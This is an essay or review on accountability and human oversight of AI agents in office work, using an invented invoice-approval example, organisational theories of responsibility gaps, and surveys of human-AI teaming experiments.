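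Finally, an agent's behaviour can change after an update, and Lou and colleagues note that users may not know it has changed. A company that has watched a clerk work carefully for a year has good reason to trust the clerk next month, but a test of an agent is mainly evidence about the version tested. An agent's permission to work with light supervision should therefore lapse when it changes, until the company has tested the new version on old invoices with known correct answers. The supplier would have to agree to announce its updates.

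The threat of dismissal or liability doesn't deter an AI agent, so someone else has to answer for it. *Risks and Controls* calls for an identifiable party to be accountable for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it. One person might take on all of this in a small company, but in a large one the people who run the process and those who set the guardrails may work in different departments. The company then has to decide how to divide the responsibility between them.

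### A worked example with invented figures

The volume of an agent's work can leave approvers too little time to check it carefully. In a hypothetical company, an agent prepares 400 invoice approvals a day, a careful check of one takes 6 minutes, and each approver has 5 hours a day for checking. Carefully checking all 400 would take 40 hours, or the full checking time of eight approvers. If the company has one approver and requires a signature for each invoice, the approver has 45 seconds per draft, which is long enough to read the agent's summary but probably too short to open the warehouse records.

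Suppose the agent instead flags 32 invoices for full review. Reviewing them takes 192 minutes, which leaves 108 minutes for 18 random checks among the other 368. Suppose also that 1% of those 368 are wrong, and that a careful check always finds the error. The table also includes a version in which the company attaches the delivery note to every draft, which cuts a careful check to 2 minutes.

| | Sign all 400 | Review flagged invoices, sample the rest | The same, with 2-minute checks |
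|---|---|---|---|
| Time per invoice examined | 45 seconds | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Flagged invoices reviewed in full | none | 32 | 32 |
| Random checks among the other 368 | none | 18 | 118 |
| Errors found per day among the 368, on average | unknown | 0.18 | 1.18 |
| Errors that pass per day, on average | unknown | about 3.5 | about 2.5 |

With 6-minute checks, the approver finds one unflagged error every five or six working days, while about 19 others pass. Random checks on this scale are more useful for estimating how often unflagged drafts are wrong than for catching errors. The company has no other reliable way of knowing that rate, but 18 checks a day is few even for estimating it. Suppose an update triples the error rate to 3%, and the company investigates whenever the approver finds at least three errors in a week's 90 checks. It would have roughly an even chance of noticing the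 change in any given week, during which more than 50 wrong payments would go through. It would also investigate unnecessarily in about one week in sixteen when the error rate was normal.

The result depends largely on how the company chooses which invoices to flag. An agent that flags only its low-confidence drafts will miss the errors it makes with high confidence. Fixed rules would be safer for some cases, such as a missing delivery note, a new supplier or a large sum. A simple program that compared the warehouse's count with the quantity on every invoice would have stopped the payment for 400 chairs without taking any of the approver's time.

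The company still has to decide who is accountable for the 3.5 errors a day that pass. If it keeps the signature rule while the approver reviews only 50 invoices a day, the approver also signs for the 350 that nobody examined and answers for errors they had no realistic chance of finding. Someone else decided that 50 checks a day were enough, or let it happen by not deciding. In most companies that would be the finance director, who can hire another approver, change the flagging rules or slow the agent down.

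A better-fitting protocol would make the approver answerable for the quality of the 50 reviews, and the director for accepting an expected 3.5 wrong payments a day. The director should have to accept that figure in writing beforehand, because few people will take responsibility for it afterwards. Whoever runs the agent would answer for keeping the error rate near 1% and for reporting any change. *Agentic Explainability* reports that regulators hold the organisation that deploys an agent responsible, not the model's vendor. The company would therefore be responsible for the errors, but it would still have to decide who within it answers for them.

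### Keeping the whole organisation involved

Having one person approve items from a queue is a narrow form of human oversight. In *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026), Thomas Herrmann, who works on socio-technical design at the University of Bochum, argues that the person checking the AI can do little unless colleagues and managers support the work. He calls this keeping "the organization in the loop", a play on "human in the loop". He draws on two cases of predictive maintenance, in which software uses sensor data to predict when a machine will fail.

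The first case was a project to introduce such a system at a German car manufacturer's chassis plant with about 1,500 staff. Herrmann used company documents and interviews with a plant operator, a master craftsman, a systems specialist and a planner. In testing, the software issued many false warnings, and an operator had to walk to the machine and inspect it each time. The operators had the same problem as the approver with 400 invoices, and they handled it with their own informal rule of collecting warnings and deciding among themselves which were urgent.

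The second case was a pump manufacturer that already used AI to spot unusual readings from pumps at its customers' sites. Service technicians and data analysts investigated the readings together, because the analysts could see what was odd about the data and the technicians could judge whether it meant trouble. Once they understood why the AI had reacted, they could protect the customer's pump, and often they could also choose to add a rule to the company's older, rule-based warning software.

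Herrmann describes ten patterns for fitting AI into an organisation. The last three in the table come mainly from other literature, and the rest from options that people in the two companies discussed.

| Pattern | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| Control-oriented workflow | Makes the AI one component of a set process, in which people either approve each step or investigate problems themselves |
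| Top-down regulation | Allows only a few "key users" to adjust the AI or its results |
| Bottom-up improvement | Lets the people doing the work try out adjustments, which a team then keeps or drops |
| Combination with conventional software | Turns what the AI detects into explicit rules |
| Explanation as an organisational task | Gives specialists time to work out together why the AI produced a result |
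| Organisational learning | Passes the findings on to other departments, such as the pumps' designers |
| Communication | Takes unclear results to meetings and keeps records for the next shift |
| Teammate | Includes the AI in team discussions but leaves the final decision to people |
| Powerful tool | Leaves one trained user to interpret the results |
| Sparring partner | Has people solve the problem first, then compare their answer with the AI's |

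The top-down and bottom-up patterns reflect a disagreement at the car plant. Middle managers feared that operators would adjust the warning thresholds to spare themselves work, so they considered giving a few key users sole control. The operators replied that such people would be too far from the machines to know which warnings mattered. Herrmann favours the bottom-up pattern because it uses the operators' experience, but acknowledges that it can lead to informal decisions that management can't follow. This is a serious drawback for accountability, because an auditor who asks why a threshold changed needs more than the shift's recollection that everyone agreed. The team could still experiment freely if it recorded each change, who made it and when it would expire.

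The pump manufacturer's practice of turning AI findings into rules is the most useful of the ten for governance. Herrmann concedes that it can look like unproductive extra work, and values it mostly because staff feel in control. Another advantage is that a written rule can show why it triggered an alarm and stays the same when the AI supplier updates its model. In the invoice case, each error that a reviewer understands could become a fixed check on all 400 drafts. The method can't catch errors nobody has understood yet, so the random sample would still be needed.

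Herrmann rates the effort of involving the organisation on eight dimensions, including quality management, explanations and continuous learning, each with four levels. At the lowest level, one trained person uses the AI alone and the supplier takes care of improvements. At the highest, the whole company and its partners regularly review how the AI performs and redesign their processes based on what they learn. Involving more people takes more working hours and brings in more conflicting interests. In return, Herrmann expects better quality, more skilled staff and more innovation. The effort makes most sense where the technology is imprecise, the problems are unusual or other people's work depends on the results. On those criteria, a company could handle routine invoices near the lower end and hold meetings only about the exceptions.

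Herrmann admits that the patterns and dimensions are "not empirically derived or substantiated", and does not measure whether any of them works. At the car plant, the project was still taking shape, so the interviews record what people expected and feared. The hypothesis that more organisational effort makes AI more human-centred is also somewhat circular, because Herrmann counts varied and meaningful work among the goals of human-centred AI, and the effort consists largely of giving people such work. The chapter leaves open whether they would then find more faulty pumps or more unpaid-for chairs.

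### Why fit is easy to claim

Management researchers had trouble defining fit long before AI agents. Venkatraman (1986), in *The Concept of Fit in Strategy Research*, found six different meanings of the word in studies of business strategy, each of which requires its own statistical test. Researchers often argued for one meaning and tested another. One study multiplied measures of companies' strategies by measures of their environments, and none of the 72 resulting combinations had a statistically significant effect on financial performance. The study concluded that fit between strategy and environment did not affect performance. Venkatraman replied that it might have used the wrong kind of test, because the theory had never specified how strategy and environment should combine. The reply is reasonable, but if 72 failed tests can be set aside for this reason, the theory needs a more precise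 definition of fit.

Current advice on AI is often no more precise. SPRING Network's *HCAI and Org Design*, a set of slides on human-centred AI from organisational consultants, presents the "best fit" of technology, processes and people as the goal of design. It contains sensible rules of thumb, such as that automation suits repetitive, independent tasks and that companies sometimes mistakenly automate variable ones. However, the only way it offers to tell whether a company has achieved the best fit is to look at how well the business does. The rules of thumb also leave it unclear whether to automate a task like invoice approval, which is usually repetitive but varies when a delivery note is missing.

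Research on affordances has a similar weakness. According to *Philosophical Issues in Affordance*, most discussion of affordances in information systems relies on hindsight. After the overpayment, it is easy to see that the software afforded careless signing. Had the year passed without a mistake, the same software and rule might have become an example of good fit. Majchrzak and Markus noted in 2012 that empirical studies were few and mostly of single cases, and that researchers had not agreed on how broadly to define an affordance. Researchers learn very little from a definition that covers all office software, but one that covers a particular manager on a particular screen may apply nowhere else.

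Agents make this worse because their affordances change with each model. A researcher who spends two years studying one version may publish the results after the company has replaced it, so a claim of fit should state the date and model version it applies to. A better model can also make a working protocol less effective. If a new model cut the error rate in the invoice example from 1% to 0.1%, the 18 random checks would find an error about once in eleven weeks. The company would make far fewer wrong payments, but the approver would have little reason to stay alert, and the checks would take much longer to reveal a rise in errors.

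Written rules also differ from what people do. Herrmann observes that management's regulations take effect only as far as they become everyday conventions. *Deviant Affordances*, which combines interviews with experiments, examines employees who use technology in ways company policy forbids. These employees are especially likely to produce something useful to the organisation when they feel deadlocked, with no permitted way to reach their goal. An approver who must sign 400 invoices by five o'clock is in that position, and might paste the drafts into a private chatbot to look for odd ones. This could catch real errors, but would send company data to an outside service. The signature rule would also appear to work, and the finance director would credit a human check that had become partly automatic. Nobody would then know why errors returned when that approver left.

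### Making a claim of fit testable

Two of Venkatraman's meanings of fit can help a company test its invoice rule. The first, fit as matching, compares two quantities without looking at the outcome. For the signature rule, the company would compare the 6 minutes a careful check needs with the 45 seconds the approver has. The match is poor, and the company can know this before it pays any invoices.

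The other is fit as moderation, in which the effect of one thing on the outcome depends on the level of another. Venkatraman gives the standard form as

Y = a₀ + a₁X + a₂Z + a₃XZ + e

Here Y could be the share of planted errors that the approver catches. X is 1 if the rule is to sign every draft, and 0 if it is to review flagged drafts and sample the rest. Z is the number of drafts a day, and e is what the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient a₃ measures how the difference between the two rules changes as the number of drafts grows. With 50 drafts a day, the approver has time to check everything under either rule, so the results should be similar. If the claim that signing every draft fits a low volume but not a high one is right, a₃ will be negative. If a₃ is close to zero, volume makes no difference to which rule works better, and the claim is wrong.

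The invoice calculation can't replace this test. The random sample catches only about 5% of the errors among the unflagged invoices. Signing every draft would catch more of them if an approver who spends 45 seconds on each one notices more than 5%. The flagged invoices would still benefit from a full review, so the better rule depends on how many errors the flags pick up and how many a person can notice in 45 seconds. A company could measure both by planting errors, provided it removes them before paying the invoices.

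Venkatraman warns that the moderation approach can't separate the existence of fit from its effects, so the company should first record the match in minutes. It should also decide beforehand what result would count as failure. A testable claim might be that an approver who receives 50 drafts a day from the agent's current version, each with the delivery note attached, will catch at least 80% of planted quantity errors. The system's records should show whether the approver opened the notes, so that the company tests the rule people follow, not just the written one. The company would have to repeat the test after an update.

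Working on misfits one at a time has some precedent. In *A method for resolving organisation‐enterprise system misfits*, Morquin, Ologeanu‐Taddei and colleagues (2023) used affordance theory to diagnose and resolve a mismatch between a university hospital's clinical processes and its supporting software. They report that the method worked and made good use of staff time. As action researchers, they took part in the change they were assessing, so the study is better evidence that such a diagnosis is feasible than that it would work well elsewhere. A company could reduce the problem of people assessing their own projects by having someone other than the agent's sponsor choose the planted errors and count how many the approver missed.

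## Theories of how roles and accountability become unclear

Accountability for the 400 chairs can fail because nobody answers for the error or because the wrong person does. The finance director may ask who had the job of comparing the invoice with the delivery note and learn that nobody did. Or the director may reprimand the signing manager for missing an error that the manager had neither the time nor the records to find. The term "accountability gap" covers both failures, because both let the people who could have prevented the error escape questioning. It helps to distinguish them, because companies usually respond to the first by naming an owner, who may be the wrong person to answer for the next error.

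### Role ambiguity

The oldest explanation is that people don't know what their job requires. In *Organizational Stress* (1964), the psychologist Robert Kahn and colleagues explained that people learn their role from the expectations that superiors, colleagues and customers communicate, more or less clearly, and then act on what they understood. Role ambiguity arises when the information they need does not exist or does not reach them. Kahn and colleagues traced it to complex organisations, rapid change and managers who restrict information, and found that people in ambiguous roles were tenser and less satisfied.

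In the invoice case, the clerk used to convey expectations to the manager without thinking about it, with remarks such as "I've checked the quantities, so you only need to look at the budget." The AI agent sends only a draft and a green tick, so the manager has to guess what is left to do.

In 1970, Rizzo, House and Lirtzman published a questionnaire for measuring role ambiguity and role conflict. Employees use a seven-point scale to rate statements about, for example, whether they know their responsibilities and how much authority they have. Six statements measure ambiguity, and eight measure conflict, in which people face incompatible demands. Critics later noticed that the ambiguity statements all describe something good and the conflict statements mostly describe something bad, so the wording might account for part of the apparent difference between ambiguity and conflict.

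A bigger weakness for work with AI is that the questionnaire measures how clear people feel. A manager who wrongly believes that the agent compares every delivery note would feel clear about the job and score well. Kahn and colleagues distinguished ambiguity in a person's surroundings from the ambiguity the person experiences. To find ambiguity in the surroundings, a company could separately ask the manager, the warehouse staff and the agent's administrator who compares the quantities, and see whether their answers agree.

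Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, use the term "authority confusion" for system designs that blur who may decide. They suggest that people become complacent and less aware of what is happening when their roles are poorly defined or consist of clicking a button. On this view, an error in approving invoices can begin months earlier, when the company divides up the tasks. Their review combines findings from separate studies into this proposed chain of causes, which nobody has yet tested as a whole.

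### Many hands

Even if everyone's role were clear, many people could each have contributed a little to the overpayment. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this "the problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. In the case of the chairs, the warehouse filed its count of 40 without alerting anyone, the administrator let the agent infer missing deliveries from old orders, the director allowed 400 drafts a day into one queue, and the manager signed.

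Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, nevertheless thinks that organisations give up too easily on holding individuals responsible. On this account, people are responsible for an outcome insofar as they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. This rules out many familiar excuses, such as "If I hadn't signed it, another manager would have", which would excuse each manager in turn and leave nobody responsible. Ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Describing the outcome precisely also helps to identify who is responsible, because somebody decided that the agent could carry on without a delivery note, even though nobody may be responsible for the whole loss.

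Thompson acknowledges that the blame these criteria assign to individuals may add up to much less than the harm. Several small lapses, each deserving only a mild reprimand, could together cost a company the price of 360 chairs.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, listed many hands in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability for computer systems. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with three colleagues, revisits all four for machine learning. A second barrier is treating bugs as unavoidable, as when a software supplier says that every model makes mistakes. A third is using the computer as a scapegoat, as when an employee says "the system approved it". The last is ownership without liability, where a firm owns and profits from software but does not answer for the damage it causes.

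Contracts can establish this last barrier at the time of purchase. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined terms of service and found that they treat an agent's actions as an extension of the user's intent. Users own the output and are responsible for it, however much the agent did by itself. Such terms settle who is accountable without regard to who had control.

AI agents can also increase the number of contributors to a task without adding any people. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a framework from the journal *Digital Society* in which the result is called a "responsibility cascade", meaning that moral responsibility is gradually lost over the steps of an agent's workflow. Suppose the company divides the invoice work among three agents. The first finds no delivery note and writes, based on an old order, that 400 chairs should have arrived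 by now. The second summarises this as "400 chairs arrived". The third compares the summary with the invoice and reports that the quantities match. The manager sees only this last report, and an investigator who examines any single step will find little to blame because each step changes only a little.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) also addresses harm that comes from a combination of steps rather than from any identifiable decision. It argues that moral philosophy, law and AI governance have not produced the records that would let anyone trace such harm. In the example, information is lost between steps before responsibility becomes unclear. A record of each step's input and output would show that "should have arrived" became "arrived" at the second step. The company could then question whoever configured that step and whoever decided to connect the three agents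 without testing them together.

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* proposes assigning responsibility at each stage, by separating who starts an action, who approves the plan, who carries it out and who releases the result. A company that did this for invoices would know, before any error occurred, who had allowed the agents to proceed without a delivery note. It would also have more names to keep up to date and more handovers where misunderstandings could arise.

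### Machines that nobody can predict

The problem of many hands would exist even if software were perfectly predictable. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines add another problem. If a machine works as its manual describes, the operator is responsible for how they use it. If it does something the manual rules out, such as failing to stop when the operator brakes, the operator lacked control, so people hold the manufacturer responsible. But if a machine keeps learning, neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do, so Matthias concludes that neither can fairly be held responsible. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

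The argument concludes too quickly that people lack control because they can't predict a particular act. A finance director can't know which invoice the agent will get wrong, but a trial on old invoices could show that it gets about one in a hundred wrong, mostly when a delivery note is missing. Thompson makes a similar point about executives, who need not have foreseen a particular subordinate's mistake to be responsible for it if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

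Matthias's argument works better for errors of a kind nobody has seen before. It does not apply when an update changes an agent's behaviour without the company's knowledge, because the supplier knew about the update and can answer for failing to announce it.

### Formal and real authority

The manager with the invoices has the right to refuse any of them, and in practice refuses almost none. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole gave the standard account of such arrangements in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions. They diverge because information is costly to obtain. In the model, a superior finds out enough to choose for herself with probability E, and a subordinate finds a workable proposal with probability e. If the superior is uninformed and the subordinate has a proposal,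 she approves it. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

(1 − E) × e

An invoice agent always submits a draft, so e is 1. If the manager has time to check 50 of 400 drafts carefully, E is 0.125, and the agent's drafts in effect determine the outcome for the other 87.5% of invoices.

The model also gives a reason for the manager to check less as the agent improves. The superior chooses how much effort to put into finding out, up to the point where

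(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

B is what the manager gains from the best decision, α is the share of that gain she can expect if she follows the agent's proposal, and g′(E) is the effort of finding out a little more. Checking is worth a tenth of B if the agent's drafts give her 90% of the possible gain, but only a hundredth if they give her 99%. A manager who stops reading the drafts may therefore be responding sensibly to a good agent, and reminding her to be careful won't change the calculation.

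Two assumptions of Aghion and Tirole's model don't suit AI. The first is that subordinates put more effort into their proposals when superiors interfere less, which gives a busy superior a reason to hold back. An AI agent has no private benefit to work for, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) rejects this part of economic theory for the same reason. The second is that the superior knows when she is uninformed. A manager who has read "quantities match the delivery note" may wrongly think they are informed.

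Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, apply a similar distinction to software companies where agents write code, automated tests check it and a person approves it. A responsibility vacuum exists when somebody makes an irreversible decision but nobody has both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. This happens when agents produce decisions much faster than a person can verify them. Approval then becomes what Romanchuk and Bondar call "ritual review". The company's records can't reveal this change because they show the same approval whether or not the reviewer understood the decision.

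They add that more automated tests make the problem worse. A reviewer who is short of time will look at the evidence that is quickest to check, and a row of passed tests is quicker to check than the code. Over time, reviewers stop routinely opening the code. This argument is about who understands the decision, but a company also cares whether the decision is right. Automatic checks can still prevent wrong payments, even if they make the manager's signature less meaningful.

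Romanchuk and Bondar claim that review collapses suddenly past a threshold, which depends on the kind of decision and the reviewer's tools. They argue that this threshold must exist but don't measure it, and their example systems are schematic. Review could just as plausibly decline gradually, with managers first skipping small invoices and then those from familiar suppliers. A company would want to know which is true before setting a daily limit. Their remedy applies in either case, because they want someone to be responsible for the whole batch or system, so that responsibility no longer rests on individual approvals.

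### The hardest checks, with less practice

A reviewer can lack practice as well as time. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, and the rest tends to be the hardest part. The operator must also step in when the automation fails, after months of having little to do. Skills fade without use, and people are poor at watching for rare events. Operators of a system that seldom fails may therefore need better training than operators of one that fails every day.

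A clerk who compared hundreds of invoices a week would learn which suppliers send goods in instalments and which round up. If the agent handles the routine invoices and passes on only the puzzling ones, the manager has to resolve them without the experience that the routine work used to provide.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can be blamed when an automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

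One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and without reliable readings the autopilot handed control to two relatively junior pilots. They had flown mostly Airbus aircraft, in which pilots monitor systems more than they fly. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. When the nose rose far enough, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

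French investigators blamed a combination of the crew's responses, their training and the feedback the system gave them. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. CNN did not mention until the second half of its story that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. According to Elish, the official standards also put the blame on pilots, because they count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under these standards, if the autopilot hands over on time and the plane still crashes, only the pilot can have failed. The signature rule has a similar effect with the invoice agent, because if a draft becomes a payment only when a manager signs it, every wrong payment is by definition a manager's mistake.

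The pilots made serious mistakes, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to recover. People in a moral crumple zone can be partly at fault, but they are blamed out of proportion to their control. The theory is hard to test because nobody has a measure of how much blame is proportionate. The pattern also has exceptions. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. By the time the public learned of the accidents, nearly two years after the first overdose, inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish suspects that crumple zones form mainly just after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has investigated. If so, a company could protect its staff by waiting for the facts before it names anyone.

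### What naming an owner does

The usual advice to companies is to name a person responsible for every AI agent. SmarterArticles reports that a September article from MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG told organisations to name a human accountable for every decision. It also told them to govern the whole system, including the developers who built the agent and the company that deploys it. SmarterArticles argues that naming someone is much easier than governing a system well, so many companies will probably only name someone.

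Suppose that after the overpayment the company makes the manager "owner of the invoice agent". The next time a payment goes wrong, the finance director will know whom to call, the manager will have to explain, and nobody will be able to say that the check was not their job. That is an improvement, particularly if the overpayment happened because each department thought another was comparing the quantities.

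But the title gives the manager no new powers. If the number of drafts caused the error, the manager now answers for a decision the director made. Having a named owner may also end the inquiry early, because the director has less reason to ask what happened and so may never learn that one person was signing 400 drafts a day. The director then reprimands the manager and leaves the number of drafts unchanged.

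Some plans for using agents would make this worse. McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* describes a scenario in which one manager with a small human team directs hundreds of agents around the clock. Nobody could check that much work. The manager could still fairly answer for which tasks the agents had, how the team tested the agents and when it switched them off, as long as the manager controlled those decisions.

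Thompson recommends something similar. Because failures in large organisations cannot always be blamed on individuals, specific people should be responsible for monitoring how the organisation works and for changing it, or recommending changes, before it fails. They should be both knowledgeable and independent, but these requirements conflict. In the invoice case, the administrator knows the agent best but may have argued for buying it. An internal auditor has no such stake but would need the administrator's help to understand the logs. Thompson also concedes that the remedy involves more people. The company benefits because each of them has a more precise job.

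A company can test whether it has proposed the right person to be accountable for an AI system's errors by asking what that person could have done about the last one. If they could only have read faster, they are the wrong person. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, ran an experiment on whether overseers still feel responsible when an AI system leaves them very few options.

### Whether there is a gap at all

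Many writers doubt that AI creates any gap in responsibility, because the company using it chose to do so, expected to benefit, and can answer for the results. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school magazine, tells managers not to use the technology as an excuse and to define in their contracts with suppliers and clients who is responsible for what. Lawmakers can also decide who is liable. The magazine gives the example of Waymo, a robotaxi company that was due to become liable for its vehicles' driving violations in San Francisco.

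The word "autonomous" makes the human choices behind an AI agent's actions easy to overlook. Engineers use it for software that runs without a prompt at every step, while philosophers since Kant have used it for a being that can give itself moral laws. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that mixing the two meanings lets companies explain a failure without mentioning anyone. If an agent deletes a database, someone defined its permissions and someone authorised its use. Medsker and Virmani still think accountability is failing, because no single person controls every step, agents act faster than people can intervene, and the law is designed for human decisions made one after another.

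Baum and colleagues offer a more developed reply to Matthias. They imagine a research-group leader whose AI agent answers dozens of messages an hour. Approving each reply would defeat the purpose of the agent, and reviewing general patterns afterwards would be too coarse to protect, say, an unpublished result. She can set the agent's rules, its priorities and the conditions for consulting her in advance, then inspect what it did and revise them. Because she had this chance to take precautions, she owes the people affected reasons for what the agent does, even if she was not at fault. They call this duty "strict moral answerability" and separate it from blame, which she might escape if the agent behaved unpredictably.

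They also distinguish four places where such oversight can fail, each pointing to a different person or group. In the case of the chairs, specification would have failed if nobody had told the agent to stop when a delivery note was missing. Translation would have failed if someone had decided on that rule but the agent's configuration didn't express it properly. Compliance would have failed if the agent had been given the right instruction and had broken it. Inspection would have failed if the logs had shown the agent guessing at deliveries for weeks and nobody had looked.

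The research-group leader both writes the rules and answers for them, but in a company different people often do these two jobs. The theory's reasoning implies that the director and the administrator should answer for the chairs, because they had the chance to take precautions. A company that cited "regardless of fault" to hold the manager who signed responsible would be contradicting that reasoning.

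Other philosophers think AI leads to an abundance of responsible people, since the developer, the company that deploys a system and its user can all be responsible for the same harm. This fits the invoice case, but people who are each partly responsible can all wait for someone else to answer for the harm. Holding only the company responsible has a similar drawback because, as Thompson points out, it treats everyone inside as equally to blame or equally excused. The US commission on the September 11 attacks chose not to blame individuals, and Thompson argues that this made its report a poorer guide for later decision-makers.

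The deniers are right about the company as a whole. It can always answer to its customers, its auditors and the courts, and no property of the agent prevents that. But who should explain what to whom inside the company is still an open question.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias identified only one of at least four responsibility gaps. They trace the gaps to organisations, laws and social habits as well as to technology, so even software that does not learn can produce them.

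| Gap | What is missing | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | Everyone took reasonable care, and the company still paid for 400 chairs |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their conduct to the people it affected | The manager can't tell colleagues why the draft reported matching quantities |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to citizens | The buyer is a city council, and residents can't find out why it paid |
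| Active responsibility | People who know they should prevent harm, and have the means and motivation to do so | The administrator knew that the agent guessed at missing deliveries but thought someone else would deal with it |

The gaps need different remedies. A record of whether the agent opened the delivery note would help the manager explain the payment, but would not make the administrator more likely to speak up. A contract that makes the supplier pay for errors would recover some money, but would not explain why they happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object to writers who treat the problem as hopeless, those who deny it exists, and those who expect a single technical or legal fix.

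Khomkhunsorn, in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* (2025), finds gaps in accountability and active responsibility, but not in culpability. Those two gaps matter more in office work, because a company can't manage for long if nobody is able to explain its payments or feels obliged to stop a bad one. If everyone took reasonable care, the company doesn't need a culprit, and looking for one may teach staff to keep quiet about an AI agent's odd behaviour.

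Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing the whole socio-technical system for "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. One is tracking, which Baum and colleagues explain as requiring that the system would have behaved differently if the relevant people's reasons had been different. The company pays because someone has counted the goods. An administrator could test whether the agent tracks that reason by changing the warehouse's count from 400 to 40 on a trial invoice. If the agent produces the same draft, it is not tracking the reason, even if the draft sounds sensible.

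The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or operates the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it. The invoice case does not meet this condition because the manager approves every payment without understanding the agent, while the administrator who understands it has no role in approvals. The company could meet the condition by training the manager and giving them control over the agent's settings, or by making the administrator accountable for the payments the agent prepares.

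## Laboratory experiments on human-AI teams

Several theories of unclear roles make predictions that an experiment could test. Most experiments on human-AI teams have instead tested whether people and AI do a task better together than apart. These experiments usually last a single session, and in many of them the person has the final say.

### What researchers have called a team

In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) reviewed experiments published before April 2025. Their search for the phrase "human-AI team" returned 552 records. The papers they discarded included 111 that used the phrase for the performance of a system containing people and AI, without describing how the two worked together. They kept 57 experimental papers, but four turned out to involve no AI. The other 53 reported 54 studies.

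They coded each team on six characteristics from the psychology of human teams: how far members depend on each other's work, whether they can swap roles, who leads, how information flows, whether they share a location, and how long the team lasts. Using the first four, they found five types of team that covered 42 of the studies.

| Type | Studies | How the members work | Who leads | Most common use |
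|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | The AI and one person take turns, and the person decides | One member | Classifying objects |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members with different roles work closely together | Shared | Aviation, military and space |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person and one AI go back and forth because neither can finish alone | One member | Games |
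| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI do the same job | Shared | Games |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members do the same job | Shared | Puzzles |

The manager who signs an agent's drafts is closest to the AI assistant type. In experiments of this type, however, the person could usually have done the whole task alone, for instance by looking at the photograph that the AI had labelled. A manager who can't open the warehouse records has nothing to compare the draft with, so these experiments may overestimate how many errors such a manager would catch.

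Hughes and Habli warn against applying results from one type of team to another. For example, findings about shared leadership from a person and an AI playing the video game *Rocket League* as a team probably won't apply where one person makes every decision. They also doubt that the AI in the largest group is more than a tool, which is part of the wider dispute over the word "teammate".

The settings were very different from an office. Of the 54 studies, 29 used an experimental or simulated set-up, 17 a commercial game, 6 a purpose-built game or platform, and 2 an educational setting such as coursework. The AI advised people in 32 studies and managed them in only 2. No study had a leader outside the team, although this is normal in companies. In the invoice case, that leader is the finance director, who decides how many drafts the manager receives.

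Hughes and Habli often found no team lifespan in the papers they reviewed, so they coded how long such a team would probably last if the task were a real job. The teams they coded as "long term" may therefore have been together only briefly. Their search also required an exact phrase in the title or keywords, so it missed experiments on "human-autonomy teams", many of which come from aviation and defence.

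### Who could see the AI's output

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, examined whether papers on human-AI teaming contain the evidence that their titles and abstracts suggest. From 419 records they chose 86 papers covering a wide range of settings and read them in full. Judged by title and abstract, 74 looked like core studies, which report direct evidence about an identifiable arrangement of people and AI. After the full reading, Shi and colleagues removed 36 of the 74 from the core. Sixteen helped to explain a mechanism but could not support the main claim, twelve were reviews or theory, and eight left it unclear who had worked with whom. They also moved four papers into the core.

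They compare a study in which endoscopists judged videos of lesions with and without AI support with one in which doctors and nurses worked in simulated four-person intensive care teams with an AI agent. Both belong to the literature on human-AI teaming, but only the second can show whether colleagues speak up when the AI seems to be wrong. Averaging the two studies' results would therefore reveal little about clinical teamwork.

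Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. Another 45 said the AI was visible without saying to whom. This is a serious gap for any claim about accountability, because people can answer only for information they had, and a forum can question them only about what it can discover.

Suppose an experiment finds that people blame the manager for the 400 chairs. If only the manager saw the draft, the finding is about one person's reliance on AI. If the warehouse staff saw it too, they could have objected, and the finding is partly about why they kept quiet. If an auditor could also read it, the manager may have checked it more carefully or written a more defensive note. Readers can't distinguish these cases unless the paper reports who could see the draft. Shi et al. point out that the same log may help colleagues coordinate or help a boss monitor them, depending on who sees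 it.

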